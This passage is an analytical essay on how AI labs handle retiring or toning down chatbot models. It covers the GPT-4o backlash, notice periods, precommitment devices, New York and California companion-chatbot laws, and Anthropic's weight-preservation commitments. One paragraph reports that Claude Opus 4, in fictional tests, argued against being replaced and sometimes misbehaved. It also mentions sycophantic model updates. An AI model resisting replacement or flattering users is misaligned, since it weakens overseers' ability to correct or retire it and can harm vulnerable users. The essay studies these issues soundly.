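An explanation should reduce resistance if it persuades people that the company isn't acting on a whim. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked as well as a real one. With twenty pages, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none at all, and 42% agreed when they heard a real one. The study was small and did not involve chatbots, but it fits the idea that people will accept an empty reason for a minor request and want a real one for a major request.

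In its guidance, OpenAI says that model transitions are part of its work on "safety, quality, and performance". That is enough explanation for a change in how ChatGPT formats lists, but users about to lose GPT-4o need to know what the model got wrong, how often, and how its replacement does on the same test. In many #Keep4o posts, users asked OpenAI to explain itself. The lawsuits gave the company a reason to keep quiet, and a frank explanation could also make healthy users feel that it regards them as patients.

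OpenAI could have avoided its worst communication failures, though, without sacrificing any safety. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. The mourners at the Claude funeral had done something similar, but they had lost the model and chose the ceremony themselves. OpenAI treated the eulogy as a joke just before it removed the model without warning, and some users took the removal as a death.

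Roon, the OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", ended the same sentence with "I hope it dies soon" and later deleted the post. The first half was a blunter safety explanation than anything in OpenAI's retirement announcement, which discussed usage. The people who most needed to hear the safety case therefore heard it in an insult from a staff member. After that, a campaigner could easily believe that OpenAI despised both the model and the people who loved it.

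The routing of sensitive messages, which many users discovered for themselves, did more lasting damage. OpenAI's release notes of 3 October 2025 gave a reasonable explanation: the system looked for signs such as acute distress, and an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled those messages as well as the slower reasoning model did. But users still had to ask which model was answering. Platformer had suggested a better rule that August, that labs should offer transparency wherever they can't offer control.

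Concealment changes what people complain about. If a subscriber thinks the new answers are cold, OpenAI can test the answers or make them warmer. If the subscriber has discovered that OpenAI was swapping models, better answers won't resolve the complaint, because the subscriber now doubts that the menu shows which model they are getting. People also start to see hidden decisions behind ordinary faults. Wu cites research by Eslami and colleagues on Facebook's News Feed, whose users formed theories about its invisible ranking from what appeared on their screens. ChatGPT's users have had grounds for similar theories. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and accidentally at a third, which it didn't correct until 4 February. A subscriber who noticed worse answers at the third setting was right that something had changed, and after the routing affair they would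 have had little reason to believe it was an accident.

If a company hides one safety change, people will be less likely to trust it when it says the next one is necessary, even when it has the evidence. Some discretion may still be justified, because a person in crisis might feel rejected by a label announcing a transfer, or reword a message to avoid being transferred. A short, neutral line naming the model would limit these risks, and OpenAI could test the wording.

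### The price of waiting

Giving notice respects people's plans and probably softens the loss, but the harmful behaviour continues in the meantime. In an invented example, removing a companion model without warning seriously harms 20 people, a month's notice cuts this to 10, and three months' notice cuts it to 6. But each month the model is kept, it harms a certain number of people whom its replacement would have protected. The table adds the two kinds of harm together.

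| Harmed by each month of delay | No notice | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | **9** |
| 5 | 20 | **15** | 21 |
| 15 | **20** | 25 | 51 |

The best notice period falls from three months to none as the model becomes more dangerous. No lab seems to have published an estimate of either kind of harm, so labs are presumably choosing notice periods by convenience or instinct.

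Giving notice is more likely to be worthwhile if the lab makes the old model safer in the meantime. It can close the model to new users on the day of the announcement and route the riskiest messages elsewhere. If these steps prevented three of the five monthly cases in the middle row, the total would fall to 12 with either one month's notice or three.

Notice also gives opponents time to organise. A petition to save GPT-4o appeared four days after OpenAI announced the second removal. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a month's warning that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode, which wasn't a safety change as far as anyone knows, and *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) soon called for keeping the old voices alongside the new ones. But users can also organise after a sudden removal, as they did in August 2025, when GPT-4o disappeared without warning and they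 got it back. As long as a company can restore a model, removing it without notice only delays the protest briefly and gives users a fair complaint about the lack of warning.

### Matching the method to the harm

When a model poses an acute danger, for example by encouraging suicidal users or giving real help with a weapon, the lab should immediately withdraw it or block the dangerous conversations, and explain why the same day. Platformer's proposal for several months' notice makes an exception only for catastrophic risk. Extending that exception to a model that is contributing to individual deaths is a judgement, but the bottom row of the table shows why it is reasonable. Users can still keep their past conversations, since they can read a saved chat without the model running.

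If a model slowly harms a minority of users, for example through growing dependence on a companion, the lab should set a fixed date for retiring it and close it to new users immediately. Until that date, the lab should route risky conversations to a safer model and give existing users a chance to say goodbye. Evidence that abrupt losses hurt people supports giving some notice. The length is guesswork, but one to three months seems sensible for a harm that builds up over many months. The lab should give at-risk users as much notice as its business customers unless it can explain why they need less, and it should offer them help from people as well as a link inside the chatbot they are about to lose.

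When a lab changes a model's tone, giving users a choice matters a great deal, and notice adds little. The lab can announce the new default and provide a setting for people who dislike it, without offering the old model as an option. It should let users choose how friendly the model sounds, but not whether it tells them they are wrong. Where to draw that line is again a judgement, because some users will find any disagreement cold, however kindly the model puts it.

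## Can a lab bind itself in advance?

A lab can resolve to keep a safety change and then give in when customers start canceling. *Precommitment* is meant to prevent this by having the lab act in advance to make reversing the change later harder or more expensive.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having fewer options can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, which makes its threat to stand and fight believable, but only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone.

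Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a sincere plan can fail. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But once enough people have built houses, dams cost less than letting the houses flood, and the government pays. People foresee this and build. The government may have meant what it announced, but refusing to pay was no longer its best choice once the houses were there.

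A lab that launches a very warm model and plans to retire it after a year has a similar problem. By then, many users may have become attached to the model, and keeping it may seem easier than facing their backlash.

### What a penalty does

Suppose a lab makes a safety change, and its users decide whether to protest. The numbers here are invented. The lab's losses cover everything it cares about, including harm to users. If nobody protests, the lab loses 1 from the change. If users protest, it loses 6 by keeping the change and 4 by reversing it, so it reverses. Users lose 1 by protesting and gain 5 from getting the old model back, so if they foresee the reversal, they protest and gain 4 overall.

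Now suppose the lab has arranged to incur a penalty of 3 if it reverses. It would then lose 7 by reversing, so it keeps the safety change. Users who protest only to force a reversal have no reason to start, and the lab never incurs the penalty.

| Situation after a protest | Cost of holding | Cost of reversing | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6 | 4 | Reverse |
| Certain penalty of 3 | 6 | 7 | Hold |
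| Penalty of 3, with a 50% chance of enforcement | 6 | 5.5 | Reverse |
| Certain penalty of 3, but holding breaks a promise to keep the old model, which costs 2 | 8 | 7 | Reverse |

The penalty works only if the lab thinks the chance of having to pay it is above two in three. Users have to believe in the penalty too, because with these numbers, protesting is worthwhile if they see more than a one-in-five chance that the lab will give in. A lab that has backed down before, as OpenAI had by the end of August 2025, will need more than a firm statement to persuade them that it won't do so again.

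People also protest from grief or principle, and a penalty won't stop them. In October 2026, eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, 凤凰网 quoted a supporter who wrote that "we are still here" and that this was neither delusion nor illness. Some of these campaigners probably still hope to win, but many would protest with little hope. If users protest anyway, a lab that has bound itself pays 6 instead of 4. On these figures, binding saves the lab money on average only if the chance of protest is below 60%. The public might want the lab to bind itself even if the chance is higher, because the safety change survives.

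### Devices the lab controls

A lab could publish each model's retirement date at launch, before anyone is attached to it. OpenAI's plan to retire ChatGPT models once they are two generations old comes close to this. A general rule also makes users of any one model less likely to feel singled out. But OpenAI can postpone any date, and few people would object, since many of those who follow retirement dates most closely want the model kept. The pressure to make an exception will be greatest for the models people love most.

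A behaviour specification is a public document that sets out how a lab's models should act. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI concluded afterwards that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own". A specification gives critics a standard to hold the lab to, but the lab can rewrite it, including after a protest.

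The tests OpenAI promised in May 2025 are a more serious commitment. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. It then committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on rough measurements or expert judgement, even when trials with users looked good. This is a sensible answer to Kydland and Prescott's problem, because OpenAI decided which evidence should take priority before it saw attractive usage figures.

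The rule's weakness is that OpenAI designs the tests, sets the pass mark and judges the result. An executive who wants to launch a model can decide that the experts' worry isn't serious enough to stop the launch. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the rule has ever stopped one, since a company has little reason to publicize a model that failed. OpenAI could make the rule much harder to evade by publishing the pass mark before testing and the results afterwards, and by giving the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth.

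The promise also applies only to launches, whereas protesters usually want an old model back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o three months after making the promise. A lab could close this gap by requiring any returning model to pass the same tests as a new one. GPT-4o might have failed them, given how it handled the self-harm conversation in Keeman and Keeman's later study.

Outside advisers can make it embarrassing for a lab to reverse a safety change. OpenAI shelved its plan for erotic conversations after its advisers objected, though staff and investors had objected too. A council whose advice stays private does almost nothing to deter a reversal. If the council can publish its advice, the lab has to overrule it in public. A veto would be a stronger constraint, unless the lab can replace the members who use it.

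Labs could also agree on a joint standard, which would reduce the number of subscribers who leave for a rival. But each lab would do best if it quietly relaxed the standard while the others kept to it, so somebody would have to check that they all comply. Competition authorities might ask why rival companies are agreeing on which features customers may have. People who dislike the standard could still turn to an open model.

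| Device | Who can enforce it | How a lab can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement schedule | Nobody outside the lab | Postpone the date |
| Behaviour specification | Nobody, though critics can cite it | Rewrite it |
| Launch-blocking test | Staff with authority to stop a release | Lower the pass mark or overrule them |
| Advisory council | The council, if it can publish or veto | Ignore or replace its members |
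| Joint standard | Other labs | Leave, or cheat quietly |
| Law | Prosecutors, courts and sometimes users | Persuade legislators, or stop offering the product |

### What American law fixes

Two American states now have companion-chatbot laws in force. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026.

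Both laws deal with suicide and self-harm. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires any AI companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to a crisis service. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and for referring users to crisis services, and to publish its details.

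They also require operators, in some cases, to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. New York operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they needn't do so more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could be misled. There, an operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

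A lab therefore can't drop crisis referrals in either state to placate angry users, at least for products the laws cover. But unlike China's rule, neither law limits flattery, affection or emotional dependence among adults. OpenAI could put GPT-4o back in ChatGPT and still comply with both laws if it kept the crisis protocol and the notices.

The New York and California rules may not cover ChatGPT. New York's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), applies to systems designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship, and exempts those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California's law covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with some exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain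 unsure whether California's law covers general-purpose products.

The money at stake is modest for a large lab. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, or about $5.5 million a year. The lab in the earlier example stood to lose far more, $72 million a year in subscriptions, by keeping its change, so the fine alone might not stop it from backing down. The greater threat is that the attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to stop the violation. In California, injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

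### The stricter laws on the way

Both states passed much stronger laws for children in autumn 2026. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). California's existing duties towards known minors appear to end on 1 January, which would leave a six-month gap.

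*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) comes much closer to fixing a model's disposition. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with them. The same duty covers simulated romance, claims to be conscious, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must either determine users' ages or apply the protections to everyone, so some adults may get them too.

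Adam's Law could also slow a retreat. Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children must assess the risks to them and take measures to reduce those risks. Once audits begin, which must happen by 2029 for existing chatbots, the operator will need an independent audit before releasing any substantial modification that its own assessment finds riskier for children. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o in about a day, but if bringing back an old model counts as a substantial modification, a lab that allows children to use it won't be able to act that fast.

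The penalties also better match the financial incentive to break the rules. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation. At that maximum, penalties for 4,800 children would equal that $72 million in lost subscriptions.

New York's governor signed its second law on 28 October. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the law also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked, and violations can cost up to $25,000 each. It covers chatbots that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", and the exemptions for customer service and technical assistance apply only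 if the chatbot can't discuss anything else, so ChatGPT would be unlikely to qualify.

Levy and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* gives the start date as 1 January 2027, while *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) gives June 2027. The attorney general's new unit for AI cases was still hiring in November, and penalties deter less when a thinly staffed enforcer is less likely to impose them.

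Users can still fight a law, but they have to persuade legislators instead of a chief executive. Drivers managed this when Congress gave in to them over the seat-belt interlock. A similar reversal looks unlikely for Adam's Law, which passed 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Children can't vote, and many of their parents want the limits.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Schelling's theory offers one explanation. A lab that wants to make its chatbot less flattering to teenagers loses less if a law makes its rivals do the same, and it can tell angry users that it has no choice. OpenAI also had simpler reasons, since Adam's parents were suing it and opposing a law named after their son would have looked terrible.

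### Promises that protect the old model

A lab can also bind itself in ways that make safety changes harder. In August 2025 Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, and according to the campaign, he gave further assurances about the old models in October. These remarks probably calmed customers at the time, but they also meant that the next safety change would look like a betrayal.

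The last row of the first table shows that if withdrawing a model breaks a promise, the lab loses more by keeping the safety change, and a penalty that would otherwise have been large enough no longer is. OpenAI did eventually withdraw GPT-4o, so its promises didn't bind it tightly. They mainly gave the campaign a fair grievance and made OpenAI's later promises less believable, including one in the retirement announcement to "always be clear about what's changing and when".

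Such promises may also carry legal risk. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had broken consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. A court might apply similar laws to a false assurance about a model's future, at least if people kept paying because of it.

A lab can avoid most of this by promising to follow a procedure for changes instead of promising a particular product. It could promise subscribers 60 days' notice of a change except when it finds a serious danger, in which case it would publish the reason on the day it acts. OpenAI already makes a safety exception to the notice it offers developers. Without the duty to publish the reason, a lab could use the exception whenever notice was inconvenient.

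### Keeping a model without offering it

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise leaves Anthropic free to withdraw any model. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it doesn't promise to act on them.

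Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have interests that matter morally, which the company called the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety: in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and although it strongly preferred ethical means, it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will make such behaviour less likely. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who value particular models, and Anthropic published a guidance page for them.

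Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights is cheap to honor, since storing weights costs far less than running a model for the public. Nobody outside the company can easily check that it is keeping the promise, and its wording leaves unclear what happens to the weights if Anthropic fails.

Preserving a retired model should make its retirement easier to accept, because the company hasn't destroyed anything. But it also keeps the retirement reversible. Anthropic noted that it would be able to make past models available again, and users know this. The research on companion communities found that people who think a company can bring their companion back tend to keep pushing it to do that. A stored model may therefore prolong both hope and protest.

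The early reactions support this worry a little. The blogger Zvi (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the commitments "excellent first steps" and then asked for some form of access to old models. One commenter on the post suggested restarting them occasionally. Zvi also warned that answering each concession with further demands may in effect punish Anthropic for conceding.

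Two months later Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its app and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its retirement interview the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, which staff review but don't edit. Anthropic didn't promise the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number.

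Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retiring it partly because many users and staff loved it. That may be harmless here, since Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it came out in 2024. But other users could reasonably conclude that a lab will keep a model available if enough people love it, and many people loved GPT-4o. Anthropic could guard against this by stating that a retired model stays available only if it passes current safety tests.

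The GPT-4o campaign suggests otherwise. Its supporters first demanded access and only later asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights, so preservation was their fallback, though an early promise to keep the weights might have satisfied some of them. Opus 3 can't settle the question because its users kept access to the model and had little to protest about. A better test would be to retire two similarly popular models, promise to preserve only one, and compare how long the protests last.

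### When the rule is wrong

The main objection to precommitment is that a lab may bind itself to a mistake. The Delaney clause, the American ban on cancer-causing food additives, bound the FDA in advance. This made the agency hard to pressure, but it also forced it to act against saccharin, which turned out to be harmless.

Chatbot rules could go wrong in similar ways. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and that it's unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might make its chatbot cold to a bereaved 15-year-old. Rules that make it slower to undo a safety change can also delay urgent fixes, such as the late-night prompt edit OpenAI made to counter its flattering update. Adam's Law doesn't exempt urgent fixes from its risk assessments, though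 a small fix may not count as a substantial modification.

An expiry date is the simplest protection. The lab or legislature keeps the rule for a fixed period, say two years, after which it lapses unless renewed. The period has to be long enough that users can't keep a protest going until it ends. Adam's Law has no expiry date. Expiry alone achieves little if renewal becomes a habit. Congress first suspended the saccharin ban for 18 months, but kept renewing the suspension, and the ban never took effect.

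The review also needs evidence, and someone has to plan in advance to collect it. The audits under Adam's Law will check whether companies follow the rules, not whether children are better off. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued, but that number could rise either because users are more distressed or because the detector has become more sensitive.

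A large lab could do much better. Suppose it restricts a feature to reduce heightened emotional attachment, which OpenAI found in about 0.15% of users, and announces that it will lift the restriction unless the rate falls by at least a fifth. It could phase the restriction in at random and compare the two groups. It would need about 235,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.12%. ChatGPT easily has enough users for this, but a small companion app does not. Because the lab has set the threshold in advance, neither a petition nor an executive who favors the restriction can change the result.

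Appeals are for people whom a good rule treats badly. A disabled user who relies on an old model to interpret emails could ask for more time with it, and the lab could agree without reopening the decision for everyone. Adam's Law allows some exceptions by letting parents change the time limits and turn on the chatbot's memory of past conversations, which is off by default. Someone outside the product team should hear the appeals, and the lab should publish how many it grants. If it grants most of them, the rule is probably too broad.

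A lab also needs to be able to tighten a rule immediately when it discovers a new danger, but it should loosen one only after a review. This protects safety changes from protest, but over several years it would also leave users with many restrictions that nobody has checked. Emergency restrictions should therefore expire sooner than other rules, perhaps after three months, unless the lab can show by then that they work.
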